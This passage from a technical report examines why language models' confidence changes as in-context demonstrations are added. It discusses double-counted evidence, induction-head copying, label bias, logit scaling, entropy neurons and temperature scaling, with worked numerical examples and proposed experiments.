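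Kim and colleagues also report better calibration once the probabilities have settled, with no loss of accuracy. However, the text they add is the model's own answers to one question, not labelled examples of a task. Their result makes the martingale failures look less general, but it doesn't show that models update correctly on demonstrations. They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

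Theorists still defend the Bayesian reading, as the title of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests a compromise, in which models are Bayesian only on average. Such a model's confidence could still be badly wrong on the particular prompt a user gives it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

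The Bayesian formula multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations as if each were new evidence, but real demonstrations often overlap. For instance, four reviews of the same film by the same critic may provide little more information about the task than one.

Suppose four demonstrations overlap so much that together they provide only as much evidence as one, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The more probable of two tasks should then have a probability of 0.75, but a model that counts all four demonstrations separately assigns it 0.988. If the two tasks give opposite answers, the model is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.988, so its signed gap is 0.24. Counting the evidence correctly would not change its answers, because the same task would still be more probable. Measuring accuracy therefore would not reveal the overconfidence, which grows with each further overlapping demonstration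 while accuracy stays the same.

One can write over-counting and discounting in the same form, by raising the likelihood ratio to a power α:

$$
\text{odds after } k \text{ demonstrations} = \text{prior odds} \times 3^{\alpha k}
$$

A model that updates correctly on independent demonstrations has α = 1. Higher values produce overconfidence, and lower values underconfidence. Falck and colleagues measured how quickly models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank and compared this with Bayesian references of this type. GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses, but its uncertainty then shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's would. If it treated labelled demonstrations the same way, its overconfidence would be worst with few demonstrations.

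Exact copies of a demonstration do not seem to have the full effect, as the repetition experiment by Wang and colleagues already suggested. Zhang and colleagues tried repetition with LLaMA-7B on film reviews:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.740 | 0.098 |
| The same demonstration eight times | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| Eight different demonstrations | 0.954 | 0.064 |

If the copies had counted as new evidence and made the model nearly certain of its answers, its ECE would have been close to 0.18, the share it got wrong. The measured ECE was well below that. But partly overlapping demonstrations may be harder to recognise than exact copies. To test for over-counting, researchers could compare eight paraphrases of one demonstration with eight unrelated demonstrations and report the signed gap for both.

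## Copying and label bias as an explanation

Demonstrations could also raise a model's confidence through copying, a simpler mechanism than task identification. Language models tend to repeat patterns from their context, so labels that appear in the prompt become more likely as the next word. If copying raises the probability of an answer whether or not it is right, confidence can rise faster than accuracy.

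### Induction heads

A language model uses earlier text through components called attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the prediction.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. It works together with another head in an earlier layer:

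1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the first "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most of its weight to the token with that record, which is "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

Induction heads can copy sequences of any tokens, including random ones. Olsson and colleagues propose that a looser form of this copying, which matches similar text as well as identical text, produces most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence is strongest for small models, where switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. For example, induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves.

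*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more recent removal experiment on synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

These experiments show that copying matters for prediction, but they don't measure calibration. Olsson and colleagues score in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model could improve on this score and still be overconfident about labels.

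### Copying on a four-shot prompt

In the film-review prompt at the start of the report, "Sentiment:" comes before each of the four labels, two positive and two negative. A head that matched only this word would give each label a quarter of its weight, so it would raise "Positive" and "Negative" equally relative to all other words. Raw confidence would rise, but normalised confidence and the answer would stay the same.

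A head that matches similar reviews can favour one label. Here are two invented sets of weights for the question "A slow start, but the ending is lovely":

| Demonstration | Label | Weight if the head matches praise | Weight if the head matches remarks about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jokes fall flat. | Negative | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| I would happily see it again. | Positive | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Two hours I will never get back. | Negative | 0.20 | 0.60 |
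| The cast is superb. | Positive | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Total for "Positive" | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose the head adds three times each label's total weight to its logit, and without this addition the model would give "Positive" a normalised probability of 0.70. Matching praise raises that probability to 0.89. Matching remarks about time lowers it to 0.41, so the model answers "Negative" with a confidence of 0.59.

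If copying usually adds probability to the label that the model already rates most likely, confidence rises but the answers stay the same. A model with 70% accuracy would keep that accuracy while its confidence rose from 0.70 to 0.89.

Copying doesn't have to cause overconfidence, though. In this example it multiplies the odds of the favoured label by about 3.3, which is the correct adjustment if the copied label is right 77% of the time and the similarity is evidence the model hasn't already used. Calibration therefore depends on whether the strength of copying matches its reliability.

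### Late heads that copy wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested copying with demonstrations whose labels were consistently wrong. In a news task, every sports article might be labeled "business". They used 14 text classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations.

With GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong demonstrations grew with the number of demonstrations on most datasets. At 40 demonstrations, the gap averaged 28 percentage points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model's tendency to choose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations taught had doubled by 40 demonstrations, so it was not just making more random errors.

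Halawi and colleagues then decoded an answer from each layer of the network. In GPT-J, correct and wrong demonstrations led to similar accuracy until about layer 13, after which the results separated. Switching off the attention heads after layer 16 recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| GPT-J | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
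| Late attention heads off | 47.6% | 64.5% |

Removing just five attention heads in the late layers, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels, and barely affected accuracy when the labels were correct. These heads attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations that resemble the question. Late heads matter less in some models, such as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where switching them off changed accuracy with wrong labels only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

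When the demonstrations had correct labels, all of GPT-J's late heads together added only about one percentage point of accuracy, which is within sampling error. If the heads also raised the probability of the copied labels, they would have increased the model's confidence with almost no gain in accuracy.

The published accuracies cannot confirm this. On two-label tasks, Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median for the whole dataset, so their accuracies do not measure how high the probability was. A direct test would use correct demonstrations and compare the signed gap with and without the late heads at each shot count.

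### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

Copying can also create a preference for a label regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues found three such biases in GPT-3.

- Majority-label bias favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. With four demonstrations of a fact-completion task, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.
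- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative.
- Common-token bias favours words that were frequent in training. On DBPedia, where all topics are equally common, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases should depend on the shot count in different ways. The table assumes demonstrations drawn at random from two equally common labels. For recency, it also assumes that each demonstration counts half as much as the next.

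| Shot count | Average share of the more frequent label | Share of total weight on the last demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Majority-label bias should appear with the first demonstration, which can show only one label, and then fade as more demonstrations balance the labels. Recency bias should fall at first and then level off. Common-token bias is already present at zero-shot and fades only if the demonstrations outweigh what the model learned in training.

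### Does label bias fade?

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, divides the label probabilities for a real question by those for an empty input such as "N/A". Its results give a rough measure of label bias at each shot count.

For example, after one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 when the input was "N/A". If it gave "Positive" a probability of 0.60 for a real review, the corrected scores would be 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer would change from "Positive" to "Negative".

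If label bias faded, this correction should help less as the shot count rises. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, AGNews | +30.0 | +15.0 | +24.9 | +5.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, DBPedia | +37.7 | +6.0 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| GPT-3 175B, SST-2 | +4.2 | +1.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3 175B, TREC (question types) | +10.0 | +18.0 | +9.5 | +21.3 |
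| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | +14.2 | +11.8 | +20.8 | +28.0 |

The gain shrank on the first three tasks but not on TREC, and it doubled for the smaller model on SST-2. More demonstrations therefore don't reliably remove label bias.

A gain from contextual calibration isn't a gain in statistical calibration. Zhao and colleagues' formula applies a softmax after the division. With two labels and no bias to remove, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.88. The labels keep their ranking, so accuracy is unaffected, but the confidence changes without justification. If the corrected values are to be used as confidences, it is better to rescale them to sum to one than to apply the softmax.

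Newer models can have the opposite of recency bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) inserted new demonstrations into fixed prompts and measured how the model's overall preference for each label changed. Predictions from Qwen2.5 models tended to move away from labels that had just appeared. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, this anti-recency bias weakened as the prompt grew from 3 to 20 demonstrations.

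The trend comes from one dataset and concerns label preferences, not ECE. Accuracy results from the same paper suggest that how much the bias fades depends on the task. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Tan and colleagues' correction raised MRPC accuracy by 4.9 points with one demonstration, 0.9 with five and, in a further test, less than 0.1 with fifteen. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were 18.0, 9.4 and 7.4 points, so a large error remained even with fifteen demonstrations. Tan and colleagues train their correction on labelled examples, so some of these gains may not come from removing label bias.

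Tan and colleagues also found that a demonstration shifted label preferences more when the model had assigned a low probability to the demonstration's label. This suggests one reason the effect fades. As a model gets better at the task, it assigns a high probability to more of the labels, so each new demonstration should shift its preferences less.

Balancing the labels doesn't remove every bias. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J four sets of news demonstrations with the same labels in the same order but different subject matter. When the demonstrations were mostly about business, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 on a balanced test set, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for the other sets. They used only one set for each subject and 100 test articles, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

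Demonstrations can considerably weaken the biases that large models learn in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models that answer questions about images, using up to 32 demonstrations with balanced labels. Some images showed something abnormal, such as a peacock with three legs. With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on these images and only 2.9 on ordinary ones.

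Weakening such a bias can also cause errors, because the usual answer is often right. On the leg-counting task, the 32-billion-parameter version gained 32.6 points on the unusual images but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. These are accuracy results, so we can't tell from them whether the model's confidence changed to match.

### Could fading bias explain the fall in ECE?

Majority-label bias could explain a rise and then a fall in ECE as demonstrations are added, because the bias is absent with no demonstrations, strongest with one, and weaker with more.

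To see how large the effect could be, consider a calibrated model on a balanced two-label task that gives every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy, a. A label bias then adds b to the logit of one label. As long as the bias is too weak to change any answers, ECE is

$$
\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(L+b) - \sigma(L-b)\bigr], \qquad L = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
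$$

The model is overconfident when it gives the favoured label and underconfident when it gives the other. The underconfidence is larger, so mean confidence falls below accuracy. Using a different prompt for each question doesn't cancel this error, even if half the prompts favour each label, because ECE groups answers by confidence, not by label.

A bias of 1.91 reproduces the ECE that Zhang and colleagues found for LLaMA-30B on SST-2 with one demonstration. In the last column below, the bias stays at that value and only the accuracy changes.

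| Shot count | Measured accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE with a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.098 |

If the bias stayed constant, the rise in accuracy alone would lower ECE from 0.163 to 0.098, which is most of the measured fall. So even if label bias caused the error, a fall in ECE would be weak evidence that the bias was shrinking. The exception is the change from four to eight demonstrations. ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.080 while accuracy stayed the same, so something other than accuracy must have improved, possibly the bias.

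This calculation shows that label bias is large enough to be a plausible cause, but not that it was the cause. The Bayesian account also predicts underconfidence after one demonstration. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by separating one-shot answers that repeat the demonstration's label from those that don't. Majority-label bias should cause overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second, whereas uncertainty about the task should lower confidence in both.

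Fading label bias is a poor explanation for the reasoning tasks, where LLaMA was overconfident. In the two-label model, a bias too weak to change the answers always pushes mean confidence below accuracy. A stronger bias can cause overconfidence, but only by making the model choose the favoured label too often, which lowers accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, however, accuracy rose while ECE stayed high.

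### Repeated demonstrations

Repeating a demonstration helps to separate copying from the effects of new information and prompt length. Zhang and colleagues repeated a complete demonstration and, in a separate test, repeated only its input and gave the label once, at the end. The table adds these results, and those at two and four shots, to the earlier figures for LLaMA-7B on SST-2. A single demonstration gave an accuracy of 0.740 and an ECE of 0.098.

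| Prompt | Measure | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different demonstrations | Accuracy | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| | ECE | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| One demonstration repeated | Accuracy | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| | ECE | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| Input repeated, label given once | Accuracy | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 |
| | ECE | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

If LLaMA-7B only copied labels, eight copies of a positive review would make it answer "Positive" to everything, and its accuracy would be about 0.50. Its actual accuracy was 0.820, so it must also have been using the content of the question. The initial drop from 0.740 to 0.693 fits a bias towards the repeated label, but the later rise doesn't.

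Prompt length can't explain the results on its own either. ECE was 0.064 with eight different reviews and 0.111 with eight copies of one review, although the prompts were similar in length. Repeating the input without its label gave an ECE of 0.219. That prompt breaks the pattern of one label per review, so the poor result may come from the strange layout as well as from the missing labels.

In the repetition experiment with Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that adding different examples lowered the within-prompt part of entropy, but repeating examples did not. This is further evidence against prompt length as the only explanation.

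The results from repeating demonstrations are weaker evidence against copying, because an attention head's weights add up to one. If every demonstration in a set appears ten times, each label keeps the same share of the weight, so a head that averages over the demonstrations would favour each label about as much as before. Different examples could still make the model more certain by giving the head a closer match to the question. The results therefore rule out a mechanism that simply counts labels, but not one that looks up similar examples and copies their labels.

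## Sharper output distributions inside the network

Task identification and copying both use information that demonstrations add to the prompt. Confidence could also rise without new information if demonstrations led the network to multiply the scores of all possible answers by a larger number. The answers and the accuracy would stay the same.

### From the hidden vector to a probability

After its last layer, the model has a list of numbers for the final token of the prompt, called the hidden vector. Three steps turn it into probabilities:

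1. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, then multiplies each entry by a weight learned in training.
2. The unembedding matrix has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying each entry of the normalised vector by the matching weight in a token's row, and adding up the results, gives that token's logit.
3. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

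With two labels, A and B, the normalised probability of A depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$
P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(z_A - z_B)}}
$$

When a model chooses between two answers, A and B, multiplying both logits by a number s above 1 makes the output distribution sharper. If A's logit is 1 higher than B's, A has a probability of 0.73 at the normal value of s = 1, 0.88 at s = 2 and 0.98 at s = 4. A is the top answer in all three cases. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities. Temperature scaling uses the same multiplication to correct calibration, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it changes entropy but not the ranking of the answers.

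Multiplying the logits can raise a model's confidence by the same amount as giving it better evidence. The figures below are invented, and each is the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative".

| Review | True label | One demonstration | Eight, all logits doubled | Eight, better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | +1.5 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | Negative | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | Positive | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
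| 4 | Negative | +0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Signed gap | | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

Entropy is the same in the last two columns, even though the model has become overconfident in one and, in the other, has learned to classify the fourth review and is underconfident. A plot of entropy against shot count would not show this difference.

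With two labels, multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes neither the answers nor their ranking by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. A single multiplier therefore can't explain the rise in AUROC that Wang and colleagues found for Mistral on film reviews. This argument is only approximate because they combined six prompts for each question.

### Vector length, entropy and confidence in LLaMA-30B

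Zhang and colleagues measured the length (norm) of LLaMA-30B's hidden vector, along with entropy and confidence, at four shot counts. They used DBPedia, which has 14 topics, and CB, which has three labels.

| Task | Measure | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Vector length | 78.8 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| | Entropy | 3.920 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.444 |
| | Confidence | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
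| CB | Vector length | 88.4 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| | Entropy | 3.857 | 1.266 | 0.935 | 0.823 |
| | Confidence | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| DBPedia | Vector length | 77.9 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| | Entropy | 4.105 | 1.438 | 0.848 | 0.718 |
| | Confidence | 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.705 | 0.671 |

On AGNews, the first demonstration made the vector longer and the output much more concentrated. The longer vector does not show that demonstrations multiplied the logits, because the model normalises the vector before computing them. If the researchers measured the length before normalisation, it has no direct effect on the logits, since normalisation divides it out. If they measured it afterwards, the division had already given every vector the same size, and any difference in length came from the learned weights, which stretch some directions more than others.

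The 17% increase in length is also too small to explain the rise in confidence. If the logits grew in proportion to the length, a probability of 0.214 would rise most if the rest were spread evenly over LLaMA's other 31,999 tokens, and even then it would reach only 0.56. The measured confidence with one demonstration was 0.821, so the first demonstration must have changed which tokens the model favoured, as well as how strongly it favoured them.

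The zero-shot entropies are further evidence that, without demonstrations, much of the probability was on words that aren't labels. The AGNews entropy of 3.92 is too high for four labels alone. If it was computed with natural logarithms, it corresponds to an even spread over about 50 tokens. Moving probability off the other words could account for much of the fall to 0.65.

On CB, the vector was slightly shorter with eight demonstrations than with none, yet entropy fell from 3.857 to 0.823. Between four and eight demonstrations on CB and DBPedia, entropy and confidence both fell. A larger multiplier can't cause this, because it raises the top probability on every question. Both can fall when probability moves from many unlikely words, and a little from the top answer, to one other label.

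The researchers can't have computed ECE from the confidence values in this table. With eight demonstrations on CB, mean confidence was 0.577 and accuracy was 0.796. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute difference between the two, here 0.219, but the reported ECE is 0.181. They must have used other probabilities, perhaps ones normalised over the labels, or other runs. This also weakens the earlier reading of the zero-shot error on AGNews as partly underconfidence, because that reading assumed the confidence of 0.214 and the ECE of 0.261 came from the same probabilities.

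### Layer by layer

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of the falling entropy. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, whose final value is the hidden vector. They took this total after each attention and feed-forward step in Mistral's 32 layers, 64 points in all, and applied the final normalisation and unembedding to it as if the network had stopped there. This gave a probability for each option letter at each point.

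The case study is a CommonsenseQA question whose correct answer is E. With four demonstrations, the probabilities of the options rose and fell through the layers, and the model ended up choosing a wrong one. With 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations, E became the most probable option at about layer 22 and remained so, while the others stayed near zero.

The case study covers a single question, chosen because the answer changed from wrong to right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applies the Tuned Lens, a variant of the method, to five models and 12 datasets. It finds that the probability of the final answer follows largely the same path through the layers whether the model is certain or not. The erratic path in the case study may therefore not be typical of uncertain answers.

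Wang and colleagues also averaged the logits over many questions. They conclude that more demonstrations raise the logits and widen the gap between the correct option and the incorrect ones, and that both changes produce near-certainty after the softmax. Their averages only partly support this. In each cell below, the first figure is the average logit difference and the second is the largest logit.

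| Model | CommonsenseQA, 4 shots | CommonsenseQA, 128 shots | Three-object puzzles, 4 shots | Three-object puzzles, 240 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.86 / 24.98 | 2.53 / 28.01 | 0.51 / 15.93 | 0.77 / 16.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 2.78 / 17.14 | 2.75 / 20.84 | 0.26 / 11.07 | 0.59 / 11.87 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 3.51 / 29.11 | 3.76 / 30.94 | 0.45 / 15.98 | 0.49 / 16.72 |

On CommonsenseQA, the difference grew only for Qwen. It shrank for Llama, and for Mistral it dipped to 2.24 with 32 demonstrations before returning to its starting value. The rise in the largest logit doesn't compensate for a difference that shrinks or stays the same, because the options' probabilities relative to one another depend only on the differences between their logits. A higher top logit can still raise raw confidence by taking probability away from words that aren't options.

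A larger average logit difference also did not always come with lower entropy. On CommonsenseQA, going from 4 to 128 demonstrations shrank Llama's logit difference but lowered its entropy on 81.2% of questions, while Qwen's difference grew and its entropy rose on 72.6% of questions. One possible reason is that the entropy combines answers from six sets of demonstrations, so it also falls when the answers from different sets agree more.

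The puzzle results fit the claim better. Mistral's logit difference rose from 0.26 to 0.59 while its largest logit rose by 7%, and multiplying every logit by the same number would not produce this pattern. But the differences remained small. With two options, they correspond to probabilities of 0.56 and 0.64.

Grouping questions by their correct answer creates another problem, because the average separation then grows with accuracy. If a model always puts its chosen option 3 logits ahead of one rival and is right 60% of the time, the correct option leads by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 logits on average. At 80% accuracy it leads by 1.8, although the model is no more confident. Plotting right and wrong answers separately would remove this effect.

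### Confidence on wrong predictions

In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters predict each next token in ordinary text from six books, given between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of preceding text. As the context grew, entropy fell and the top probability rose, both for tokens the models predicted correctly and for tokens they got wrong. The researchers describe this as growing overconfidence.

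The sharpening is real, but it isn't proof of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated model can also become more confident on the predictions it gets wrong, as in this invented example:

| Context | Predictions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Long | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |

Although confidence equals accuracy in every row, mean confidence on wrong predictions rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because the longer context justifies higher confidence in all the model's predictions, including those that turn out wrong.

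Hu and colleagues didn't measure calibration error, but their models improved with longer contexts. The average log loss of Yi, one of the three models, fell from 2.105 with the shortest contexts to 2.015 with the longest (the paper labels this "perplexity", but its formula gives the log loss). The paper also reports average entropy but doesn't compare it with the log loss. That comparison would show whether the extra confidence was justified.

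Part of the sharpening probably comes from repetition. Token probabilities tended to improve more when the same five-token phrase appeared more often in the added text, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. Induction heads should produce this pattern, but the correlations don't show that they caused it.

Books also differ from demonstration prompts because they have no repeated question-and-answer layout and because extra pages add new information as well as length. Even the shortest context in the experiment, about 2,000 tokens, is as long as the whole window of the original LLaMA models that Zhang and colleagues tested. These results therefore provide little evidence about the first few demonstrations, where ECE measurements disagree most.

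More direct evidence comes from demonstrations, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA on 100 randomly chosen reasoning questions and found that a larger share of its wrong answers had high confidence when the prompt contained more demonstrations or the model was larger. At the accuracies they report for LLaMA-30B on CommonsenseQA, a sample of 100 would contain only about 35 to 40 wrong answers. The written explanations in the demonstrations may again be a cause.

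### Neurons that lower confidence

Some parts of a network change its confidence but barely affect its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies the neurons in the last layer, the individual units of its feed-forward step. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. A few, called entropy neurons, add a large pattern in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

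An entropy neuron writes to the hidden vector in a direction the unembedding ignores, but it still affects the model's confidence because normalisation rescales the whole vector. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the two labels' logits differ by 2, so the model's confidence is 0.88. If the neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to the vector, the total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. Normalisation then divides by twice as much, which halves the part of the vector that determines the logits. The logit difference drops to 1 and the confidence to 0.73, but the top label stays the same.

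In this example, the vector before normalisation became longer while the model became less confident, the reverse of the pattern on AGNews. The vector's length alone is therefore a poor guide to confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average value and measured the change in the model's log loss. Then they repeated the replacement while holding the divisor in the normalisation step at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The entropy neurons must therefore act largely through the divisor. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

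One neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

The same neuron is active on repeated text. The researchers took 100 tokens of ordinary text, repeated them once, and measured the model's entropy on the second copy. Entropy fell sharply there because the next word was predictable. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average on the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Disabling induction heads, which help the model copy earlier text, also reduced the neuron's activity, which connects the neuron to copying.

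This kind of limit on confidence might explain why eight copies of one film review did not make LLaMA-7B nearly certain of its answers, but nobody has tested this. Stolfo and colleagues used running text and repeated passages, did not vary the number of demonstrations, and named question answering as a topic for future work.

They also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from how often words appear in the training data overall. These neurons add different amounts to different logits, so unlike a common multiplier they can change which label ranks highest. If they respond to demonstrations, they could help weaken common-token bias, but this too is untested.

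### Calibration in the last few layers

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found that a model's confidence keeps changing after its answer has settled. They decoded answers from each layer and computed their accuracy and ECE. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on the humanities subjects of MMLU began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. ECE rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell until layer 31. They call this fall a confidence correction phase, in which the network reduces its overconfidence without changing many answers.

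The curve looks like the rise and fall in ECE that Zhang and colleagues report, but its horizontal axis is depth within one run, not the number of demonstrations. The prompts consisted of a question and its options, and the experiment did not vary the shot count. If the late correction were weaker with one demonstration than with eight, ECE at the output could follow a similar curve as demonstrations were added. Plotting ECE by layer for each shot count would show whether this happens.

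Measurements from the middle layers need caution because the final normalisation and unembedding were trained only on the last layer's output. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applies the method to zero-shot detection of fake news, warns that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word, not an answer letter. At the final layer, computing confidence over the whole vocabulary instead of just the two answer letters changed ECE by at most about 0.05. The definition of confidence therefore seems to matter less at the output than in the middle layers, at least when the answers are letters.

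Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream along which a small push improved ECE without lowering accuracy. This shows that the direction can affect calibration, but not that the model normally uses it to do so, and they describe their evidence for a dedicated calibration mechanism as weak. If a model is overconfident, any change that moderately lowers its confidence without changing its answers will reduce ECE.

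### Testing whether demonstrations change the scale

The measurements by shot count are correlations, and the interventions did not vary the shot count. A decisive experiment would combine the two by intervening at different shot counts. The version below holds the divisor in the final normalisation step fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

1. Run the same questions with one demonstration and with eight, where the longer prompt contains the shorter one. Record the divisor for each question.
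2. Run the eight-shot prompts again, but replace each divisor with the one from the same question's one-shot run.
3. Compare mean confidence, normalised over the labels, in all three conditions.

In LLaMA and similar models, replacing the divisor multiplies all the logits for a question by one number. The answers can't change, so accuracy stays the same by construction and any change in confidence comes from the scale. Here are two invented outcomes for a model that is right 85% of the time with eight demonstrations:

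| Condition | Mean confidence if the scale matters | Mean confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Eight demonstrations | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Eight demonstrations, one-shot divisor | 0.80 | 0.91 |

In the first outcome, the divisor accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15 rise in confidence. In the second, it accounts for almost none of the rise, so the demonstrations must have changed the logits in some other way. The signed gap shows whether the change in scale harmed calibration. With eight demonstrations, the gap is +0.07. With the one-shot divisor in the first outcome, it is −0.05, so the larger scale would have turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

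The same method would work for entropy neurons. The experimenter would set these neurons to their one-shot activity during an eight-shot run, and do the same to randomly chosen neurons as a control. A run with eight copies of one demonstration would test whether the neurons respond to repetition rather than to new examples. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on a model's internal activity as it answers, but these shift the confidence the model states in words.

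A null result for the divisor would not rule out sharpening, because earlier layers could multiply the difference between labels before the final step. Researchers can look for this using only the model's outputs. On a two-label task, they would plot each question's logit difference with eight demonstrations against its difference with one and fit a straight line. A slope above 1 would mean that the differences had grown in proportion, a nonzero intercept would indicate a shift in label bias, and the scatter around the line would show how much the demonstrations changed the logit differences for individual questions in other ways.

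## Correcting confidence at each shot count

Correcting a model's confidence also tests explanations of why it is miscalibrated. If demonstrations only sharpened every answer distribution by the same factor, dividing the logits by one number at each shot count would correct the error. One number won't be enough if the error comes from label bias or from differences between prompts.

### One temperature for each shot count

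Temperature scaling replaces the model's confidence with

$$
\hat{q} = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}
$$

where zⱼ is the logit of label j and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing any answers. Researchers choose the T with the lowest average log loss on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept apart from the test.

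Guo and colleagues found that a single temperature was enough to correct the confidence of most of the image and text classifiers they trained. On the film reviews behind SST-2, it cut one network's ECE from 0.066 to 0.018. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each label, the multipliers were nearly equal, so the error in these networks was mostly a matter of scale. Unlike these networks, a language model behaves like a slightly different classifier with every new set of demonstrations.

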